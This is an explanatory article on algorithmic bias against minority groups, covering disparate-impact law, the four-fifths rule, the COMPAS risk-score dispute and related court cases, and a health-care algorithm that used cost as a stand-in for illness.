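# AI bias and discrimination against minority groups: documented cases and why governance has struggled to address them

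## How an automated decision can discriminate, and how the law tests for it

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when software that scores, ranks or identifies people treats members of an ethnic or other minority worse than others. Courts use such software to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, welfare offices to choose which claims to investigate, police forces to match a face against a database, and employers to sort job applications. Some of these systems add up points on a form, others learn rules from millions of old records, and the newest are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. One system can apply the same rule to a great many people, so a flaw in it can harm hundreds of thousands, whereas the same flaw in one clerk's habits might harm a few dozen.

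United States, European Union and British law forbids discrimination based on certain traits, including race, ethnicity, sex, age and disability. People who share such a trait form a protected group. Most of the harm automated decisions do to these groups comes from ordinary technical choices, and few developers intend it. Following a single decision from start to finish is the easiest way to see where the harm arises.

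### From old records to a decision

Suppose a retailer wants software to sort applications for warehouse jobs. A vendor, the company that builds and sells the system, starts with the retailer's records of ten years of applications and what became of each applicant. The vendor then picks a label, the recorded outcome that the software will learn to predict. The retailer wants to know who will be a good worker, but the records don't show that, so the vendor uses something they do show, such as whether the retailer hired the person. A learning program finds patterns in the records that go with the label and produces a model, a formula that turns a new application into a score. The retailer is now the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions about people, and it sets a threshold of 70. Applications that score above the threshold go to a recruiter, who sees the scores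 and decides, and the rest get a standard rejection letter.

A group can be disadvantaged at any of these points. *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, by the Leadership Conference, a coalition of US civil rights organisations, gives examples for most of them.

- The records may carry old discrimination, as when Amazon trained a recruiting program on ten years of résumés from a mostly male workforce and the program learned to mark women down.
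- The label may measure the wrong thing: arrests reflect where police patrol as well as who commits crimes, and one US health-care program used past spending to stand for illness.
- A permitted piece of data, such as a postcode, may be a proxy, which means that it carries information about a protected trait.
- The file may hold too few members of a group for the program to learn much about them, which may explain why some face-analysis tools worked almost perfectly on lighter-skinned men and failed repeatedly on darker-skinned women.
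- The threshold may turn a modest gap in scores into a wide gap in outcomes.
- People may defer to the score against their own judgement, a habit called automation bias, or act on it in ways that distort the next round of records, as when police make more arrests in a district because a program sent them there.

Raising the threshold for passing can reduce a minority's chance of passing relative to the majority's, even if nobody's score changes. Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves of the same width, with the minority's average a third of a standard deviation lower. If the threshold lets through 80% of the majority, about 69% of the minority pass, which is 87% of the majority's rate. If it rises until only 20% of the majority pass, about 12% of the minority do, or 60% of the majority's rate. When only 5% of the majority pass, about 2.4% of the minority do, or 48% of the majority's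 rate.

### Why deleting the race field is not enough

Removing race from the data often fails to prevent discrimination because other variables act as proxies for it. In a segregated country, a ZIP code (the US postcode) is a strong clue to a person's race, and so are surnames and language preference.

A hypothetical town shows how a program that never sees race can still discriminate. Past recruiters there hired 30% of majority applicants but, out of prejudice, only 10% of equally able minority applicants. They ignored addresses. Equal numbers applied from each group, but 80% of minority applicants live in the northern postcode and 80% of majority applicants live in the southern one. The hiring records therefore show a hiring rate of 14% in the north and 26% in the south. A program trained on these records will learn that a northern address predicts rejection, a real pattern in the records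 that has nothing to do with ability. If the employer now interviews only people whose predicted chance of being hired exceeds 20%, it excludes everyone in the north, which is 80% of minority applicants and 20% of majority applicants. The program therefore passes minority applicants at a quarter of the majority's rate, whereas the prejudiced recruiters hired them at a third of it.

Real datasets have hundreds of columns, and a model can infer race by combining many that are each only weakly related to it, so there may be no single proxy, such as postcode, to delete. Many of these columns also contain information relevant to the job. A gap in someone's work history, for example, might be related to both race and experience, so deleting it would also remove information about experience.

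Deleting race from the data also prevents anyone from comparing results across racial groups. To make such comparisons possible, the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* tell employers to keep records of their selection results by race and sex. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), the federal agency that enforces the law on job discrimination, adopted the guidelines together with three other US agencies. If an employer kept no such data and a group is under-represented in the job, the agencies may infer that the selection process harmed the group. It is usually sensible to leave race out of the model but make it available to whoever checks the model.

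### Two legal ideas: treatment and effect

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on job discrimination, makes it unlawful to refuse to hire a person "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group without adequate justification.

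European and British law call disparate treatment "direct discrimination" and disparate impact "indirect discrimination". *Concept of discrimination* (2000), an article of the European Union's directive on racial equality, defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination arises where an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of a given origin at a particular disadvantage, unless there is an objective justification.

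The second idea entered US law through *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a power plant in North Carolina. Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two written aptitude tests for every job above the lowest tier. Chiraag Bains, the civil rights lawyer who wrote The Leadership Conference's study, notes that the company introduced the tests on the day Title VII took effect. Black applicants, whom the state's schools had long served badly, met the requirements far less often than white applicants, and neither requirement had been shown to relate to job performance. A unanimous Supreme Court held that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", regardless of the employer's intent. Congress added the rule to the statute in 1991.

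Bains argues that software makes this rule more necessary than it was for paper tests. A claim of disparate treatment usually depends on someone's intention, and there may be no discriminatory intention behind a learned model. Even where a model does sort people by race, the applicant has no way of knowing it. A claim based on effects can start from the outcomes, and the court process may then force the company to disclose how the model works. Bains is an advocate for the doctrine, but this part of the argument seems right whatever one thinks of disparate impact in general, because a model can produce unequal outcomes without a prejudiced programmer, as in the town with two postcodes.

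### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

In the US, courts test the claim in three steps, and the burden of proof shifts between plaintiff and defendant. This account follows Title VII, which covers employment, but housing and credit laws use much the same steps.

First, the claimant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The claimant should compare the people selected with those who were qualified and available, so a difference between a firm's staff and the city's population proves little. Courts typically also want statistical significance, which means less than a 5% probability that chance alone would produce such a gap. The claimant normally has to isolate the practice at fault, but if the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the statute says the court may treat the whole process as one practice. This exception could matter a good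 deal for models whose inputs interact in ways nobody can separate.

Next, the employer must demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Duke Power lost at this step. A software deployer may not meet this test by showing that its model is accurate, because accuracy is measured against the label. A model could predict very well whom the prejudiced recruiters would have hired and still be no help in identifying who can do the job.

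Last, even if the employer justifies its practice, the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose with less harm to the group and that the employer refuses to adopt. Software makes this step easier in one respect, because developers can usually build many models with about the same accuracy from the same data, and some will produce smaller disparities than others.

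There is disagreement about how closely a less discriminatory model must match the original's performance. Upstart, a US company that uses AI to decide on student loans, agreed to let a civil rights law firm monitor its lending model. According to The Leadership Conference, the monitor found no proxies for race in the model, but it found that the model approved Black applicants at lower rates and identified alternatives that would narrow the gap. Upstart declined to adopt them because they predicted defaults slightly less well. The monitor considered the loss too small to matter in practice and thought a court would agree, but no court has ruled on the dispute.

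A housing case illustrates the three steps more fully. Mary Louis, a Black woman with sixteen years of perfect rent payments, applied for a home with a housing voucher, a public subsidy towards the rent. Screening software from SafeRent Solutions led to her being refused. According to The Leadership Conference, the formula left out the roughly 73% of the rent that housing authorities would pay directly to the landlord, so voucher holders looked less able to pay than they were. Black and Hispanic people are over-represented among voucher holders, which creates the disparity. It is hard to see a business need for a score that misjudges who can pay, and counting the voucher was an available alternative. SafeRent settled for almost $2.3 million, so no court gave a final judgment on these arguments.

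Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden US employers to adjust test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. If a minority group scores lower on a hiring test, the employer therefore cannot set a lower threshold for that group, which might be the first fix an engineer would try. The employer may look for a better test, but must apply it to everyone alike.

### The four-fifths rule, worked through

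The 1978 Guidelines supply a rule of thumb for the first step, which is to divide a group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group. If the result, now generally called the impact ratio, was below four-fifths (0.8), US enforcement agencies generally took it as evidence of adverse impact, their term for the disparity in step one. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the existing requirements might apply to selection tools that use AI. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), has since called the Guidelines unconstitutional, arguing that they push employers to decide by race, but its opinion does not amend the statute.

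Suppose the retailer's software screens 1,000 majority applicants and advances 200, then screens 500 minority applicants and advances 60.

| | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Minority | 500 | 60 | 12% |

The impact ratio is 12 divided by 20, or 0.6, well under 0.8. At the majority's rate, 100 minority applicants would have advanced, 40 more than actually did. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the software were equally likely to advance any applicant, a gap this wide would occur about once in ten thousand tries.

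With one-twentieth as many applicants, the software would advance 10 of 50 majority applicants and 3 of 25 minority applicants. The rates would still be 20% and 12%, and the ratio would still be 0.6, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about half the time. Two more successful minority applicants would close the gap. Under the Guidelines, a low ratio may not count when the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. The agencies may then look at results over a longer period or at results from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere.

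Software usually handles very large numbers of people, which causes the opposite problem. Suppose a system advances 20% of 100,000 majority applicants and 17% of 50,000 minority applicants. Its ratio of 0.85 passes the rule of thumb, yet 1,500 fewer minority applicants advance than would at equal rates, and chance is not a credible explanation. Under the Guidelines, such a difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". A ratio above or below 0.8 therefore does not settle whether a system discriminates, although people often treat it as if it did.

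The ratio also depends on who applies. The Guidelines mention that an employer's ratio may fall if it recruits hard among minority communities and draws more applicants with little experience, and may rise if it puts off all but the strongest minority candidates. The ratio also changes with the outcome being compared. The retailer's software rejects 80% of majority applicants and 88% of minority applicants, and the ratio of those rejection rates, 1.1, makes the result seem almost harmless, although the ratio of selection rates is 0.6.

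A ratio of 0.6 shows that the groups fared very differently, by more than chance would explain. It does not show whether the software caused the difference or the two groups of applicants differed in relevant experience, or whether the employer has a good reason for the practice. Those questions are part of the rest of the claim. The ratio also does not measure how often the software rejected people who would have done the job well. Measures that do compare errors between groups can conflict with one another, as the dispute over the COMPAS risk score in US criminal courts showed.

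### Discrimination by design

The discrimination described so far is by effect, which requires no intent. Discrimination by design occurs when someone builds or configures a system to single out a group. In US employment law this is disparate treatment, and business necessity is no defence to it. The two types can overlap, as in a 2023 lawsuit that a renter and a housing group brought against the property company Harbor Group over a chatbot that automatically turned away people with housing vouchers. The configuration was deliberate, but federal housing law does not protect voucher holders as such, so the plaintiffs had to argue from the effect on Black renters, who hold vouchers in disproportionate numbers. The parties settled.

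In Xinjiang, in north-western China, police use a data platform against the Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is based on a copy of the mobile app that officials use to work with the system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The organisation reverse-engineered the app between January 2018 and February 2019, with help from a security company in Berlin. The platform combines data from face-recognition cameras, wifi sniffers, police checkpoints, banking records and home visits, as SecurityWeek reported, and flags people to officials as potential threats. Human Rights Watch found that officials then detain some of them and send them to political education camps. Experts cited by the UN at the time estimated that up to a million people were held in such camps. Anti-discrimination law cannot prevent this, because it depends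 on a court that can make the defendant justify a disparity, and in Xinjiang the targeting is the policy of the state that controls the courts. Because the app is the authorities' own software, it is strong evidence of what they wanted officials to look for, but Human Rights Watch obtained its copy in early 2018, so it cannot establish how the platform works today.

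## Risk scores in criminal courts: COMPAS

Judges who set bail or pass sentence have to guess whether a defendant will offend again, and many American courts give them a score to help. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is probably the most disputed of these scores. A private company, Northpointe (now equivant), designed it to help prison and probation departments choose treatment and a level of supervision for each offender. Courts later began using it in decisions about who goes free.

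### What goes into a score

Staff compile a COMPAS report from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. *Machine Bias*, the 2016 ProPublica investigation that made the tool widely known, counted 137 questions, none of them about race. equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018) that most of these questions only identify needs and play no part in the risk score. The risk score depends mainly on criminal history. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin described one defendant's report, which listed 21 questions and answers on matters such as his number of past arrests and returns to custody while on parole. Drug use and criminal associates also affect the score, and Northpointe told ProPublica that education and employment do too. Any of these factors could act as a proxy for race. The company keeps secret how much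 weight each one carries.

The software compares the defendant with a reference population and produces scores from 1 to 10 for several risks, including general recidivism (any new offence) and violent recidivism. Scores of 1 to 4 are low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. A score describes how people with a similar record tend to behave. Someone who has never been violent can therefore score medium or high for violence if he is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision before.

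Courts use the scores at different stages. Broward County in Florida uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Wisconsin's prison service adopted it statewide in 2012, and its staff attach the results to the report that a judge reads before sentencing. According to Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*, the most widely used risk assessment tool in the US is the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed. The *Online Appendix* to research on Virginia by the law professor Megan Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) lists the states that used some form of risk assessment at sentencing as of August 2023, including Alabama, Hawaii, Idaho, Illinois, Nebraska and Oregon, as well as Colorado for sex offenders.

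### ProPublica's test in Broward County

ProPublica chose Broward because it is a large county with strong open-records laws. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched names and dates of birth to court and jail records up to April 2016 to identify new arrests. They defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. To compare errors, they used 7,214 people with enough follow-up and treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

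A false positive is a person whom the score flagged but who was not arrested again. The false positive rate is the share of such people among everyone who was not rearrested. The false negative rate is the share of people whom the score had rated low among everyone who was rearrested.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
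| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Flagged people who were rearrested | 63% | 59% |

The score had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest (45%), compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who had none (23%). Errors in the other direction favoured white defendants, since nearly half of the white defendants who were arrested again had received low scores.

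When ProPublica excluded medium scores and counted only high ones as a flag, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones, a wider gap in relative terms. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reanalysed the data and found that, among people with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.7 times, so longer criminal records do not explain all of the gap.

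ProPublica checked 400 of the matches in its data and found that nearly 4% joined a score to the wrong person's record. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a more serious mistake: among people with less than two years of follow-up, the reporters had kept those with a new arrest and dropped those without one. This raised the overall rearrest rate from about 36% to 45%. It also inflated the share of flagged people who reoffended, but it hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, so the central finding still holds. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same records and reported evidence of a disparate impact on Hispanic defendants, whom the argument over Black and white error rates had mostly left out.

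### Northpointe's reply, and why both sides could be right

Northpointe measured the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, known as the positive predictive value (PPV). By ProPublica's own count, it was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. A flag therefore indicated about the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups and, if anything, slightly understated the risk for Black defendants. Three outside critics, Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp, tested calibration, which requires each score from 1 to 10 to correspond to the same probability of reoffending in every group. Chouldechova reports that COMPAS met this requirement, at least approximately.

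Overall accuracy was also about equal, though not impressive. ProPublica found that the score ranked pairs of defendants in the right order 62.5% of the time for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants, compared with 50% expected by chance. Northpointe objected that this part of the analysis made the tool look worse than it was by including people with short follow-up. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended including them because the statistical method accounts for differences in follow-up time. ProPublica calculated the error rates separately, so this dispute does not affect them.

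Neither side had its sums wrong. The two groups had different base rates, meaning different shares of people with a new arrest, and Chouldechova showed that this makes it impossible for an imperfect score to satisfy both sides. The proof uses a single equation:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR the false negative rate, p the group's base rate and PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend. The equation follows from counting people. The share of the whole group that is flagged and reoffends is p × (1−FNR). For each of these correct flags there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the share of the group that is wrongly flagged. Dividing that by 1−p, the share that does not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

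Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have base rates of 50% and 30%, and a score has a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| All who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The score flags 60% of reoffenders in each group, which is 300 people in A and 180 in B. Since 60% of flags must be correct, it flags 500 people in A and 300 in B in total, so 200 people in A and 120 in B are flagged wrongly. That is 40% of the 500 people in A who would not reoffend, but only 17% of the 700 in B. Someone who would not reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in A as in B, even though the same share of flags is correct in both groups.

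The equation shows that some imbalance is unavoidable under these conditions, but that does not justify an imbalance of any particular size. If a better score raised the PPV to 80% in both groups and still flagged 60% of reoffenders, the false positive rates would fall to 15% and about 6%, narrowing the gap from 23 percentage points to 9.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about calibration that needs no threshold. A calibrated score can give future reoffenders the same average in both groups, and non-reoffenders the same average in both groups, only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. When the score is expressed as a probability, calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, p. This means p = py + (1−p)x, where y is the average score for reoffenders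 and x is the average for non-reoffenders, which rearranges to p(1−y) = (1−p)x. If x and y are the same in both groups but p is not, the equation can hold for both only when x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. The paper also proves that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to human judgement as well as software, so a court would face the same conflict if it replaced COMPAS with judges' intuition.

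### Choosing between errors

A court can choose which kind of equality to give up. It could keep the PPV equal and lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level. Chouldechova calculated that, on the Broward data, the score would then miss around 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. The court could instead let the PPV differ, for example by setting a higher threshold for Black defendants. Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be better, because even a small difference in PPV leaves much more room to even out the error rates. But Black and white defendants with the same score would then be treated differently because of race, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on disparate treatment.

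Mathematics alone cannot determine which error is worse. A false positive may keep someone in jail who would have harmed nobody, and a false negative may release someone who goes on to hurt another person. Estimates that Chouldechova cites put the cost of a false negative at 2.6 to more than 15 times that of a false positive, a range too wide to settle much. Which error is worse also depends on how the court uses the score. If defendants flagged as high risk are given places on a drug programme, a false positive does little harm and may even help, and the group flagged more often gets more of the help. But if they are jailed, the same error rates mean that innocent members of that group lose more of their freedom.

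A deeper problem is that everyone in this dispute measured reoffending by new arrests, which miss crimes the police don't solve. Chouldechova cites FBI figures from 2015, when American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people recorded in the Broward data as not reoffending may have committed crimes without being caught.

Recorded base rates are misleading if the police catch reoffenders from one group more often than reoffenders from another. Suppose that 60% of the people in both group A and group B reoffend, but the police arrest five in six reoffenders from A and only half of those from B. The records will show base rates of 50% and 30%, the same as in the table above. A score could then pass a calibration test because it accurately predicts arrests. The Broward data cannot show how much of the gap between 51% and 39% arises this way, so neither ProPublica's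 error rates nor Northpointe's PPVs can be taken as facts about crime.

### What judges did with the scores

A risk score affects defendants only when a judge acts on it, and the best evidence on how judges respond comes from Kentucky and Virginia, with tools other than COMPAS. In a brief on both states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) write that the effects depend crucially on how judges use the scores.

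Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. In June 2011 a new law required judges to consider the score in every bail decision and recommended that they not require money bail for lower-risk defendants. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examined more than a million cases from before and after the change. Judges set money bail much less often at first, but the share of defendants they released rose only a little, and they gradually returned to their old habits. White defendants appeared to gain more than Black ones, largely because judges in rural and mostly white counties changed their practice more than judges in the cities. After allowing for different regional trends, Stevenson found that the law had no effect on the racial gap in detention. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a Kentucky Law Journal article that cites this research, attributes the state's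 disparities to the tools themselves, which goes further than Stevenson's regional comparison supports.

*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges in the same state overrode the recommendation against money bail more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for moderate-risk white defendants. Stevenson told Criminal Legal News that judges seemed to read "moderate" as fairly safe when the defendant was white and as a warning when the defendant was Black. If so, even a score that treated the groups identically could widen the gap between them. Adjusting the score would not remove this disparity, which has a different source from the one Chouldechova analysed.

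In a later paper, Albright separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Kentucky judges had the scores both before and after June 2011, but from then on cases below a certain score also came with a recommendation of leniency. Cases above that cut-off serve as a comparison. Leniency became more common below the cut-off even though judges already had the scores, which suggests that the recommendations did more than inform them about risk. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame, because releasing someone who then commits a violent crime is less damaging if the official advice was to release. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* (2025) notes that places often introduce scores and recommendations together, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The people who choose the cut-off are therefore setting bail policy, perhaps more than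 those who build the score.

Virginia gave judges risk scores for felony sentencing, with explicit instructions to use them to help reduce the prison population. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no detectable fall in incarceration and no detectable gain in public safety. An earlier version of the paper found that judges did respond to the scores, giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, though the influence faded over the years. But judges also tended to be lenient with young defendants. Although youth raises predicted risk, judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy, so they were in effect discounting one of the strongest predictors. According to the abstract of a lecture Stevenson gave at Harvard's data science initiative (HDSI, 2021), the research also found racial disparities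 both in the Virginia score and in how judges applied it. *Judging Risk*, which combined Virginia sentencing data with a survey of judges, found that use of the scores varied greatly and that judges disagreed about their value.

These findings suggest that a state that buys a risk-scoring tool to shrink its prisons or narrow a racial gap may achieve neither, even if the tool predicts as well as its maker promised. They don't show that judges do better without a score.

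### Two courts on untested tools

In Eric Loomis's case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether judges may consider a risk score produced by a secret formula when sentencing. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. He scored high on all three risk scales in his COMPAS report. The sentencing judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, which together suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge sentenced him to six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

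On appeal, Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose workings Northpointe would not reveal, that the score judged him as a member of a group, and that it took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments in July 2016, less than two months after ProPublica published its findings. The judges reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 answers about his record and that the trial judge had seen no more of the formula than he had. They also found that using sex made the predictions more accurate, and noted that Loomis had not brought an equal-protection claim, the usual constitutional challenge to unequal treatment by the state. The court upheld the sentence, finding that the trial judge had "essentially" given the score "little or no weight".

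It did set limits. A judge may not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, may not let it settle whether an offender can live safely in the community, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every presentence report that contains a score must also carry written warnings:

- Northpointe treats the way it weighs the factors as a trade secret.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals.
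- Some studies have questioned whether the scores rate minority offenders as high risk disproportionately.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe developed it for prison and probation services, not for sentencing.

These limits are weaker than they sound. The same opinion allows judges to use the score to pick low-risk offenders for alternatives to prison, and it is hard to see how a judge could do that without also using it to decide who goes to prison. The warning about minorities includes no error rates or advice on how far to discount a Black defendant's score. The court did not require Northpointe to disclose anything, or Wisconsin to complete a validation study before its courts continued using the tool.

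The Supreme Court of Canada was stricter in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, who was serving two life sentences, is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. He challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. Matychuk notes in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* that the results can affect a prisoner's security level, parole hearings and escorted leave from prison.

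Canadian statute requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is accurate. The court held, seven to two, that the service had broken this duty because it had known for years of concerns that the tools might be culturally biased, but kept using them without doing any research to check them, even though such research was feasible. The two dissenting judges read the duty more narrowly, as a rule to keep correct records of things like age, convictions and test scores.

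Ewert's constitutional claims failed. To show discrimination, he needed evidence that the tools overestimated the risk that Indigenous prisoners posed, and there was none, largely because the prison service had never done the research. That same lack of evidence had won him the claim about accuracy. The court declared that the service had broken the law, but the declaration did not itself ban the tools or change his security level. The case also did not cover every score the service uses. Leitch, in *The Constitutionality of Classification*, examined another, the Custody Rating Scale, a 12-item form that recommends a security level, and argued that some items have no predictive value, particularly for Indigenous prisoners.

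Wisconsin and Canada had much the same problem: nobody had validated the risk tool on the people it was scoring. Wisconsin dealt with this by mentioning the missing study in a warning to judges, whereas in Canada the failure to do the study was itself unlawful. A prisoner in Canada could therefore win without proving that the score was biased, which is close to impossible without the formula or the data.

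## A US health-care algorithm that used cost to stand for illness

Researchers testing COMPAS had to use rearrest as a stand-in for crime, but researchers testing a hospital score could measure illness more directly, using the hospital's own diagnoses and blood tests. The score's developers had trained it on the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores with the diagnoses and test results and found that, at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.

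### The programme and its score

Many large US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose who gets in, assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the US each year. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the tool in the study as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group sells through its subsidiary Optum.

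The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment in the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received background data on each patient and considered whether the programme would help.

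Outsiders who study commercial software can usually observe only its results. Obermeyer and colleagues had the model's input data, its scores, the label it was trained to predict, and each patient's later health and spending. They finished the analysis before they contacted the manufacturer, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish.

### Same score, different health

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Based on earlier research into how these measures relate to survival, the gap in diabetes severity implied a 30% difference in the death rate, and the gap in blood pressure implied a 7.6% difference.

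The count of conditions may understate the gap, because a doctor has to see a patient to diagnose anything. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits per year than white patients (4.31 versus 4.94), even though they were sicker.

To measure the effect on access to the programme, the researchers ran a simulation. They replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast, because the simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which nobody can know in advance, and only swapped white patients for Black ones.

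### How an accurate prediction of cost became a biased measure of need

The model used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same spending that year. At the median score, it was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, it was $35,541 and $34,059.

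Cost understates illness in Black patients because the health system spends less on them than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, it spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients. Among those with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144.

A hypothetical example shows the effect. Ellen, who is white, and Joan, who is Black, have the same four chronic conditions. Ellen sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $3,000 per condition, or $12,000 a year. Joan struggles to get time off work and misses appointments, so her care costs $2,400 per condition, or $9,600 a year. A model using their past claims correctly predicts that each patient's costs will stay about the same next year. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000, Ellen gets a nurse and Joan doesn't. Joan would need a fifth condition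 to qualify. More accurate cost predictions would not help her, because the model already predicts her costs correctly.

Everyone in the study was insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain the spending gap. The paper suggests two other causes. Poorer patients find it harder to get to a clinic or arrange child care, and Black patients may trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them. In one trial the paper cites, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when they were randomly assigned to a Black doctor. The hospital also spent less on specialists and planned inpatient surgery for Black patients and more on emergency visits and dialysis, which would make sense if some of them were getting care late.

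### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, without race, and changed only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

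| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of patients selected. Care management saves money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and it raises spending on primary care. So even if a hospital runs its programme partly to save money, avoidable cost is a better target than total cost. The model trained on avoidable cost identified more of that cost than the total-cost model did, and it also selected more Black patients. In a disparate-impact claim, it seems to be an alternative that serves the hospital's purpose with less harm.

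The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. This replication largely addresses one caution in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026), that the study examined a single medical centre. The paper also cautions that the study examined a single algorithm.

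The researchers and the manufacturer then retrained the model with the same patients and inputs, but on a new label that combined health with cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The result came from a test, and the researchers said only that they hoped the improvement would reach a future version of the product. The new label was also imperfect, because a count of diagnosed conditions depends partly on who gets to see a doctor.

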